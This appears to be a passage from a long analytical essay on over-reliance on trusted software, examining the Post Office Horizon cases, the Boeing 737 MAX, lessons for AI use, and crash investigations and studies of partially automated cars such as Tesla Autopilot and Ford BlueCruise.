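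Horizon could also seem more reliable than it was. When it showed a false shortfall and a court convicted the sub-postmaster, the system appeared to have detected a theft. Each wrongful conviction could then count as a success, and anyone who judged the system by its results would have become more confident in it.

### The presumption that computers work

The courts are a clearer case of over-reliance than the Post Office. Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces this rule to the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, which abolished the requirement for prosecutors relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which had recommended the change, accepted the view that most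 computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data, but Horizon's false shortfalls were not immediately obvious and did not come from data entry mistakes.

A defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that might have shown one. The rule also doesn't account for how cases reach court. Prosecutors see only the branches with shortfalls, so a system that is very reliable in general can still be wrong in half the cases they prosecute. Suppose that in one year an accounting system shows a false shortfall in one branch out of 1,000, and that one sub-postmaster in 1,000 steals. The system is right about 99.9% of the honest branches, but about half of the shortfalls it reports are false.

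In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked lawyers and technical experts whether the law should change. One possibility was to make prosecutors prove that the software worked before using its output. The ministry warned that this could affect the speed of prosecutions. According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), it also warned that new rules would not deal with people who deliberately withhold evidence, as happened in the Post Office cases. In September 2026 the ministry's website listed the exercise as closed but still gave no outcome, so the presumption that computers work correctly appears to remain in force.

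For premise 3, the rule matters more than the Post Office's motives. It let an accounting program's output help send people to prison without requiring the prosecution to check that the program was reliable. Lawmakers did this for computers in general, so Horizon was trusted even though its own record had not justified that trust.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS did what its specification required, but the specification was flawed because it allowed a single sensor to activate the program.

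The pilots of the first flight could not have relied too much on MCAS, though people often cite these crashes as examples of too much trust in automation. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the agreement of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so a good record could not have led them to check it less. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, so the Ethiopian crew's position was somewhat different, but they too were struggling against the program rather than relying on it.

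If anyone relied too much, it was Boeing and the FAA. Boeing relied on pilots to make up for a weakness in the software, assuming they would recognize the problem and counter it within seconds. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. Boeing's long record of building safe airliners may have made this delegation seem reasonable, which would be a version of premise 2 applied to a manufacturer instead of a program. But a US House committee that reported on the crashes in 2020 also blamed Boeing's competition with Airbus and its wish to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Those pressures could have led to the same decisions without any unusual trust.

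The FAA also treated the first MAX crash as a serious warning, but it misjudged the risk of waiting for a software fix. Its analysts estimated that without a correction the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

The MAX accidents therefore support premise 1 in its broad sense. They support premise 3 only in that a missing safeguard made a failure deadly. They do not support premise 2, because MCAS was new to airliners and had no track record on them to trust.

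### What carries over to AI

AI developers and their customers could easily repeat AECL's mistake of reusing software without the safeguard that had made it safe. Suppose an insurance company uses AI to draft letters, and employees correct them before they go out. Customers rarely complain, so the company decides that the AI is reliable and stops having employees check the letters. But complaints were rare because of both the AI's drafts and the employees' corrections. Before removing the check, the company should count how often employees changed a draft, which the number of complaints won't show.

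The *Royal Majesty*'s problem could recur where AI agents pass work to one another. One agent may mark a figure as a guess, and the next may use it as a fact because nobody designed it to look for the mark. People who check only the final result could miss the error, as the ship's officers did when they recorded the position every hour from the one receiver that was wrong.

Courts face a harder problem with AI than with Horizon. Academics in the Probable Futures project called the presumption outdated in their response to the ministry, because parts of the justice system now use AI whose outputs are uncertain, including tools that identify suspects and write crime reports. Asking whether such a system was "working correctly" may not help much. A face-matching program can work as its developers intended and still sometimes name the wrong person, so a court needs its error rate for similar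 cases.

Police in England and Wales are also about to use AI to sort and summarize the material from investigations, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Ministers hope to extend the summaries to all forces in 2027. The defence depends on disclosure to learn about evidence that might help it. If a summary left out a report of a software fault, the defendant might have no way to rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly. The Home Office promises rigorous testing and says the tools will support officers' judgement, not replace it. But officers may not have time to open the original files, since the reform is meant to save that time.

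Other features of these cases apply less well to AI. Once Hager knew how fast to type, he could reproduce the Therac-25's bug whenever he wanted, and AECL could then correct the code. A language model's bad answers are harder to reproduce and to remove. Interlocks are also easier to design for a radiation beam than for a language model, because engineers can state in advance which combinations of beam and turntable are dangerous. They can similarly define dangerous actions for an AI agent that makes payments, but no simple device can block a misleading summary.

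Unlike AECL and the Post Office, AI companies openly warn users that their products make mistakes. These warnings should make it harder to tell someone with a complaint that an error is impossible. They may not do much to make users check everyday output, since Skitka's students followed a faulty aid even after hearing that it was not completely reliable.

### The selection problem

People study these four cases because they ended badly. Nobody holds an inquiry into an organisation that trusted its software, dropped a check and came to no harm. Accidents are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous trust is. Suppose nine in ten organisations trust their software, and trusting it has no effect on accidents. Nine in ten accidents would still happen in organisations with that trust, and someone who studied four accidents would have about a two-in-three chance of finding it in all of them.

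Leveson's review has the same weakness. In 30 years of investigating software accidents and reading reports on them, she found that in every case someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident couldn't occur. This discredits those assessments. But if nearly every large safety-critical project has one, projects without accidents would have them too, and the pattern would not show that the assessments make accidents more likely.

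Leveson contrasts these cases with the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable facts as evidence, not predicted probabilities. The Navy lost about one submarine every three years before the programme began in 1963. In the next 54 years it lost none that the programme covered, compared with about 18 at the old rate. This comparison is better evidence than the accidents alone because it includes the uneventful years, but much else about submarines changed after 1963. Leveson also chose the programme because it has the best safety record she knows of, so this case, too, was selected by its outcome.

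Dismissed warnings are subject to the same bias. After a disaster, investigators look for earlier reports, which then seem unmistakable. In Marietta, though, the patient's own cancer doctor at first took her reddened skin for a symptom of her disease or a normal reaction to treatment. How unreasonable AECL was to doubt the early reports depends partly on how many similar complaints turn out to have an innocent cause, and nobody has published that figure. AECL had less excuse for its later answers, because by then it had several reports of the same kind of injury.

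The Therac-20 is the closest these cases come to a control group. It had the same data-entry bug as the Therac-25, but it also had hardware interlocks, and it hurt nobody. Comparing the two machines therefore isolates the effect of the interlocks much better than studying the six overdoses could. The comparison can't isolate the effect of trust in the software, because AECL may have left the interlocks out of the Therac-25 to save money.

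Better records of minor failures would help, but few organisations keep them. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study which found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. The tripped fuses in Chicago were the sort of evidence AECL needed, but they seemed only a nuisance that came with each new class of students until Borger went looking for a software bug.

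## What crash investigators found about partially automated cars

Crashes of partially automated cars often leave better evidence than the Therac-25 accidents did. The car may store its speed and whether the driver braked, and some models also record where the driver was looking, so investigators can sometimes check whether the driver had stopped paying attention instead of inferring it from the crash.

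### What the driver still has to do

A car with *partial driving automation*, which engineers call Level 2, steers itself and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise combine adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows behind slower traffic, with a feature that keeps the car in its lane. BlueCruise also lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, while a camera on the steering column checks that they are looking ahead.

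These systems don't respond to every hazard. If a car has broken down in the lane ahead, the driver may have to brake or steer. Many cars also have automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when a collision seems imminent, but it misses some hazards too.

A driver who only watches the road may catch most of what the system misses, as people in the 1993 flight simulation did when monitoring was their only task. But the driver may have to keep watching for hours. A driver who also reads a map or a phone is likely to miss more.

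### Bugs, known limits and driver errors

When a partially automated car hits a lorry that has broken down in its lane, the cause may be a bug, such as a programming mistake that makes the software discard a clear radar reading. It may be a known limit, if the designers never expected the car to brake for a stationary lorry at that speed and left this to the driver. Or the driver may have made an error unrelated to the system, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. Over-reliance can turn a bug or a known limit into a crash, because an attentive driver might have stopped in time, but it doesn't explain why a driver pressed the wrong pedal.

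The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a known limit of this kind in Ford's BlueCruise. Above 65 mph, the cruise control deliberately does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a road sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford did not want its cars to brake on a fast road for no reason. Emergency braking still operates at these speeds, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to brake for a stationary vehicle in conditions such as high speed and darkness.

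Ford's engineers knew about this limit, but drivers had little chance of learning about it. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but it did not mention the 65 mph rule. Experience might not have helped either, since someone could drive behind moving traffic for months without approaching a stopped car at 70 mph. Ford's emergency braking did well in safety tests, but the results would not have revealed the limit because the fastest test with a stopped car ran at about 50 mph.

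### The Autopilot investigation

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, began investigating Autopilot after Teslas crashed at scenes where emergency crews were working. It deepened the inquiry (EA22-002) in June 2022 and closed it in April 2024. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), staff reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the investigation.

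The other 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions. In 111, it left the road after the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. In the remaining 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these frontal crashes killed a total of 14 people.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains how drivers switched off the automatic steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough overrode the steering but left the cruise control on, so a driver who did this without noticing could end up in a car that held its speed while nobody steered it. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that staff studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. The software seems to have done what Tesla intended, so the problem looks like one of Leveson's flawed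 requirements rather than a coding error.

The frontal crashes are the best evidence about attention. For 109 of them, staff had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, including 19 where it was visible for more than ten. At 70 mph, a car travels about 510 feet in five seconds. In only 8 crashes was the hazard visible for less than two seconds.

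Few drivers used this time to brake or steer. In the 135 crashes where staff could determine the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

These figures are good evidence that most of the drivers were not ready to take over, but weaker evidence that they were not looking, because a driver may see a stopped lorry and wait for the car to brake. Some people in De Waard's simulator may have done this, and the NTSB cites research suggesting that drivers sometimes notice a hazard but expect the automation to handle it.

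A hazard may also be visible before a driver can recognize it. From 500 feet away, a stopped car looks much like a moving one, and at night the main clue may be that it appears to grow larger. People who don't expect a stopped car on an open highway may take longer to notice this. This delay could explain some crashes where the hazard was visible for five or six seconds, but it is a poor explanation for those where it was visible for more than ten.

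The drivers had also met Tesla's requirements for showing they were paying attention. In the Teslas that the NTSB had investigated earlier, Autopilot checked for attention by measuring the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, which doesn't show where the driver is looking. Even that check could be lax. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on before a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, it detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

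NHTSA concluded that Autopilot only weakly checked whether drivers were paying attention, and that its design encouraged them to leave the driving to the car. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. Other makers' systems that the agency tested let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to trust the system too much. This fits premise 3, but it supports premise 2 only loosely, since a driver who trusts a car because of its name is not relying on its record.

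In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot, about two million vehicles. It accepted that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and promised to make warnings more effective and show more clearly which features were on. NHTSA treated the problem as a safety defect, though its finding did not depend on any mistake in the code. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another to assess whether the recall had worked.

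### Why the investigation gives no crash rate

NHTSA's files have the same selection problem as the earlier accidents, because they leave out drivers who saw the hazard and stopped. Suppose 10,000 people using Autopilot come up behind a stopped lorry that the system misses. If 9,950 brake in time and the other 50 crash because they aren't looking, every crash in the files will involve an inattentive driver, even though 99.5% of the drivers were attentive.

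The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 54% of the Autopilot crashes with usable timing. People driving without automation also hit things they had time to see, so judging whether that figure is unusual would require the same figure for similar crashes in cars without automation. Comparing crash rates would also require knowing how far people drove with and without Autopilot on similar roads. This investigation had no comparison group, though some later studies do.

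The count of crashes is also incomplete. Tesla's cars report crashes automatically, but only if they have a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna, and usually only if an airbag or similar device has deployed. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police record. If Autopilot crashes were typical, a count based on airbags would miss more than four out of five of them.

Comparing manufacturers is also difficult. Since 2021, they have had to report certain crashes that occur while partial automation is on or shortly after it turns off. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 and Ford 35, according to the NTSB. These totals don't show how much more likely Teslas are to crash, because Tesla learned of most of its crashes automatically, while Ford learned of one fatal BlueCruise crash from an internet forum two weeks later and of another when the NTSB contacted it a month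 later.

### The San Antonio crash

The NTSB's 2026 report covers those two Ford crashes. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston in a Ford Mustang Mach-E, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. On a highway in San Antonio, his car hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was going about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. The NTSB could not establish why the Honda's driver had stopped, but his blood alcohol was nearly four times the legal limit.

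The road was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. Another driver had just avoided it with a quick lane change. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid it. The Ford's driver told police that he saw "a black thing, and that's about all."

The known limit of Ford's system with stationary vehicles probably explains why the car did not brake. But the module that should have stored what the sensors detected recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module had lost power, although the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. Without that record, nobody can completely rule out a bug.

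A different module recorded the driver's gaze. During the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the central screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. Elsewhere, the same report puts his total time looking at the road at no more than 0.4 seconds. He had been following directions to a charging station, and later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

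The car had warned the driver twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, because he had looked away for at least five seconds each time. During the last five seconds it gave no warning and classified him as attentive. Its timer restarted whenever it detected him looking at the road, even for 0.2 seconds. A driver who kept looking away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 could therefore spend 96% of a trip not watching the road and get no warning.

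In the 30 seconds before the crash, the driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. This counts as distraction under the standards of Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates car safety. It expects top-rated cars to detect when a driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, even if the driver keeps glancing back.

### The Philadelphia crash

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman driving another Mach-E, also in hands-free mode, hit a stopped Hyundai at 72 mph on a highway in Philadelphia and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the Hyundai's driver had stopped behind it to help. The crash killed the Prius's driver, who was standing in the road, and the Hyundai's driver, who was getting out of his car.

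The Hyundai would have been visible for about five seconds at that speed, or less if another car blocked the view. A car ahead of the Ford had swerved round the stopped vehicles, then crashed into a barrier, but the NTSB could not tell exactly when that car had changed lanes.

The module that had failed in San Antonio worked in this crash. The Ford's sensors detected a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but the software gave the detection a confidence score of 0, and emergency braking required a 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for the driver to react.

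The driver-monitoring system classified the woman as looking at the road, with high confidence. But its photograph from two seconds before impact showed her holding what looked like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in another Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone. The system consistently classified him as looking through the windscreen, because it could detect the direction of a driver's gaze but not a phone in the way.

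The NTSB estimated that the woman's blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal threshold of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. The monitoring system was designed to detect distraction, not impairment.

She was also driving about 27 mph over the limit, which roadworks had reduced to 45. At 45 mph, she would have had almost eight seconds to see the Hyundai instead of five. The car would have had only about 40% as much kinetic energy, and emergency braking would have been more likely to help. Ford offered a feature that adjusted the car's speed to the limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. Even with the feature on, she could have set the car to go 20 mph over the limit, and at 65 mph she would have had only about half a second more to see the Hyundai.

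### Whether the Ford drivers relied too much on the car

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which it attributed to over-reliance on BlueCruise. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the road were contributing factors. In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction caused by over-reliance and misuse. The driver's speed and Ford's failure to make BlueCruise limit it properly also contributed.

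The San Antonio crash provides much better evidence of over-reliance. The record of the driver's gaze shows how little he watched the road, so his inattention doesn't have to be inferred from the fact that he hit the Honda. The manual required him to keep his eyes on the road at all times. He had bought the car new and it had travelled almost 12,000 miles, so he had probably had time to learn to trust it, as premise 2 predicts.

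A driver steering by hand would also find it hard to look at a screen for four seconds out of five, because the car would soon drift out of its lane. But people crash ordinary cars while looking at navigation screens too, and nobody can know how often this driver would have looked up if he had been steering.

In Philadelphia, investigators inferred the driver's inattention from the photograph, a distraction warning 26 seconds before the crash, and her failure to respond. That is reasonable, but a driver with that much alcohol in her blood might have failed to respond in any car. The investigators could not establish how familiar she was with BlueCruise, so there is no evidence that she had come to trust it because of its good record.

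If the known limit explains why the cars did not brake, fixing every bug in BlueCruise would not have prevented either crash. The argument about trusted software can then apply only if premise 1 covers known limits as well as bugs.

### Investigations and crashes in 2026

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver assistance system. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how FSD handles poor visibility, after a Tesla using it killed a pedestrian. In 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

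Sun glare, fog or dust can blind the cameras that FSD relies on. The software is supposed to detect this and alert the driver to take over. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes nine incidents, including the pedestrian's death, in which the software did not detect the problem in time. Tesla updated the software after the death, but the update would have affected only three of the nine incidents.

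Poor visibility is a known limit of cameras, but failing to detect poor visibility is a separate problem that a bug or a badly chosen threshold could cause. A driver who has learned that the car warns when its cameras can't see may assume that the cameras can see whenever there is no warning. Skitka would call this an error of omission. The nine incidents don't give a failure rate, and the regulator suspects that Tesla's records missed others.

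In July 2026 the regulator sent Tesla 24 requests for information and gave it until 12 August to reply. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the website Electrek, one request concerned an internal Tesla document about radar, which Tesla began removing from its cars in 2021. The document might show whether the company already knew how badly its cars would cope without radar. The inquiry also covers a 2024 change that turned FSD's visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound.

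Another of the agency's 2026 inquiries concerns Comma.ai, which sells a device that adds partial automation to other companies' cars. An inquiry does not establish that the device is defective. If it failed, investigators would have to find out whether the fault was in the device, the car or the connection between them.

People may link a crash to automation before anyone has checked whether it was on. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation covered 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. The agency found that 81 of them were unrelated to Autopilot or happened when it was not fully on, and it could not reach a conclusion about another 131. After an October 2026 crash in Fairfield, the use of partial automation was still unconfirmed, so that crash is not yet evidence about over-reliance.

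In another 2026 crash, a car hit a house in Texas, and investigators found that the driver had overridden the system. Drivers can do this by accident, as the 111 Autopilot crashes suggest, so the finding alone doesn't show what this driver meant to do. But the driver had intervened, and an investigator who blamed complacency and assumed the driver had left everything to the car would have missed that.

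## Whether drivers grow complacent and whether crashes increase

Crash records leave out the drivers who stopped in time, so researchers have to watch drivers who mostly don't crash to find out how common inattention is. They have to compare cars with partial automation to similar cars without it to find out whether it causes more crashes.

### Watching for hazards in a simulator

In Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton's *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), people sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards. They detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as the drive went on. Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) reports that detection fell by 30% between the beginning and the end.

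Rice University (2019) describes a similar experiment with 60 licensed drivers. They had to pick out vehicles that were stopped dangerously at junctions, sticking out into their lane, and ignore those stopped safely. Accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, it was about 88% at best.

In the 1993 flight simulation, people whose only task was monitoring caught almost every failure. These drivers had no other task either, so having only one task doesn't guarantee good monitoring when the task is long or the hazards are hard to judge.

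Misplaced trust probably doesn't explain the decline, because the researchers had asked the drivers to look for exactly these hazards. Participants in the 2018 experiment also found watching for them demanding and stressful, whereas people who had left the job to the car would presumably have found it easy. Neither experiment compared a reliable car with an unreliable one, so the results are evidence that supervising is tiring, but they don't show that a car's good record makes drivers careless.

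### Seeing an obstacle and expecting the car to act

A driver can watch the road and still fail to brake. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment with 106 Volvo Cars employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that steered itself and followed another car at about 70 km/h (43 mph), almost without fault. After half an hour, the car in front swerved around either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the driver about three seconds to avoid it.

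In the first of three experiments, 30 drivers got brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders to pay attention. The car braked for the obstacle by itself. Only six drivers steered away, and only one did so before the car started braking. During the half-hour, eleven drivers took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

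For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake, but it warned them if they looked away too much. Sixty of them had also been told in a half-hour class that the car could not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer. The warnings worked, and these drivers had their eyes on the road 93% of the time shortly before the obstacle appeared. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit it.

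Reminding drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes either. Half of the trained drivers got these reminders as well as the warnings about looking away, and nine of those 30 crashed. Seven of the 30 who got only the warnings crashed, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Many of those who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realized too late that it wouldn't. One driver who hit the rubbish bag had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. Another explained that the car had made no errors up to then, an example of premise 2 after only half an hour.

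Some of the 21 may also have been inattentive. About six of the 16 trained drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who didn't crash. The five who crashed in the second experiment are the clearest cases of attentive drivers crashing, since all of them had their eyes on the road throughout those five seconds.

Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, while those who didn't crash averaged 3.8. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and someone who has just driven into an obstacle may report high trust to explain why they did nothing. The drivers also knew they were in a test, with two researchers in the car, and some thought that hitting the object probably wasn't dangerous, so they had less reason to brake than people on a real road.

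The second experiment also tested for a first-failure effect. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers let it drift, and fifteen minutes later five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag. Either the drivers learned little about obstacles from the drift, or their trust had already recovered.

Training may work better when drivers can recognize the situation in advance. DeGuzman (2019) taught 16 people to identify predictable failures of an automated car. They put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in these failures than in unpredictable ones. This is encouraging for known limits, but drivers cannot be trained to recognize a residual bug.

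Drivers can fail to take over for reasons other than complacency. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study in which 32 people rode in a partially automated car that reached its steering limit in a bend. None of them stayed in their lane. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to respond by steering, partly because they first had to get their hands back on the wheel. Since all of them failed, the most likely explanation is that the car left them too little time.

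Inaction is also not always a mistake. In *Do you trust me?*, an experimenter hidden in the back seat acted as the automation and made a sudden evasive manoeuvre. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants let the car complete the manoeuvre. The paper takes this as evidence that they trusted the car, although they were not asked. Grabbing the wheel during a swerve can make things worse, so trust may have helped these drivers.

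In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) gave people visual tasks of various lengths and then showed them a road scene. The time they had spent looking away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. But they only had to press a button, whereas Victor's drivers had to decide whether they had to deal with the hazard themselves, which many of them found difficult.

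### What drivers do over several weeks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research organisation, has worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to film people driving partially automated cars on ordinary trips. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the drivers were at first about as attentive with the system as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. When the car controlled only its speed, Reagan and colleagues did not find more disengagement than in manual driving.

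The researchers then extended the trial to 29 drivers in three groups. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the groups separately because Volvo had updated the software between them. Group A consisted of the original ten drivers, whose data were re-analysed. The table gives the percentage of time on limited-access highways that drivers spent handling a phone, the car's controls, food or other objects.

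| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B behaved as premise 2 predicts. They were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it in the first two weeks, and more distracted with it in the last two. However, group B's figure for the last two weeks comes from only 0.6 hours of driving. Drivers were distracted for a quarter of that time, about nine minutes, and spent nearly all of those minutes on eating, grooming and similar activities, while their use of phones and screens fell. One or two long meals could account for much of the figure.

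Group C used Pilot Assist far more, so its figures are more dependable. Its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start, and this barely changed over the month. The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), calls this unexpected and suggests that they may have relaxed sooner because they drove so much on roads where the system worked well. If so, the effect described in premise 2 took days instead of weeks. But the researchers had also emphasized the systems' benefits when training group C, whereas the earlier training had emphasized their limits, and the software had changed too.

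The drivers also chose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may turn on Pilot Assist first, so distraction can be a reason for using the automation as well as a result of it.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, watched 14 people who had never used partial automation drive with Tesla's Autopilot for a month. If the car detected no force on the steering wheel, it showed a silent visual alert, then added sounds, then slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of silent alerts rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the silent alert before the sounds started.

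Around the silent alerts, drivers spent much more time with both hands off the wheel in the fourth week than in the first. Glances at places such as their laps rose by 9 percentage points, but glances at the car's screen fell by 8, so the total time they spent looking at the road cannot have changed much. The study did not compare these drivers with people driving by hand, and one driver accounted for 12 of its 16 lockouts.

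The field studies together are good evidence that many drivers do other things while partial automation is on. The evidence that this gets worse with experience is weaker and comes mostly from groups that used the system very little.

### Insurance claims and crash rates

More distraction does not necessarily lead to more crashes. A driver who reaches for a drink while the car keeps itself in its lane may be safer than one who does so while steering with one hand. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an affiliate of IIHS, measures the net effect by comparing insurance claims for cars with and without particular features.

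In an early bulletin, HLDI reported that Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, appeared to be preventing crashes. IIHS (2020) cautioned that these results came from just under 9,000 insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for one year) and were not statistically significant. The benefit disappeared in larger HLDI studies. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and that ProPILOT Assist did not reduce claims further. BMW's partial automation also had no significant benefit beyond that of the other safety features.

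Insurance claims include many minor crashes in car parks and on slow streets, where hardly anyone uses partial automation, so claims data could hide an effect on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore used police reports from 17 states and examined only crashes that the systems might prevent. She estimated miles driven from odometer readings and adjusted for the driver's age and gender.

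At first the Nissan results looked very good. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance features, those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle. Rogues with emergency braking, collision warnings and adaptive cruise control but no ProPILOT Assist had 54% fewer.

But the apparent advantage of ProPILOT was just as large on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less. It could hardly have prevented many crashes there, because below 37 mph its lane-centring works only behind another vehicle, and drivers have little reason to switch it on. Something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Cicchino found that the difference was greatest in the dark, and that Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better of Nissan's two sets of headlights. The BMWs had no significant reduction in lane-departure crashes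 on either kind of road.

Neither the insurers' data nor the police reports recorded whether the system was on at the time of the crash, so a study that finds no significant change may have missed an effect in either direction. If drivers use partial automation for a fifth of their highway miles and it doubles the crash risk while it is on, their highway crashes rise by only 20%. If it halves the risk, they fall by 10%.

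The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. Nissan Rogues with only emergency braking and collision warnings had 49% fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle. One reason may be that emergency braking does none of the ordinary driving. Even drivers who trust it completely still have to steer and control their speed, so they are less likely to stop paying attention.

### Manufacturers' figures

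Tesla's own statistics are far more favourable to partial automation. In its safety report for the third quarter of 2024, the company counted one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot on and one for every 1.29 million miles without it. Taken at face value, these figures mean driving with Autopilot was more than five times as safe.

Road type could explain much of that gap. Cicchino notes that in 2021, American drivers covered 26% of their miles on interstate highways but had 10% of their crashes there. Other roads therefore had about 3.2 times as many crashes per mile. If people used a system only on interstates, it would appear about three times as safe as driving elsewhere even if it had no effect on safety. She also cites a 2024 study by Noah Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot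 were closer than the company had reported.

Comparing Teslas with the national average introduces more problems. The average includes old cars with worn brakes and no automatic emergency braking, and many drivers who couldn't afford a new car. Most crashes also don't set off an airbag, so if a company counts mainly airbag crashes and compares them with all police-reported ones, its cars could seem several times as safe even if they crashed just as often. Even airbag crashes may go uncounted. The NTSB found that Ford's system for collecting data from its cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed.

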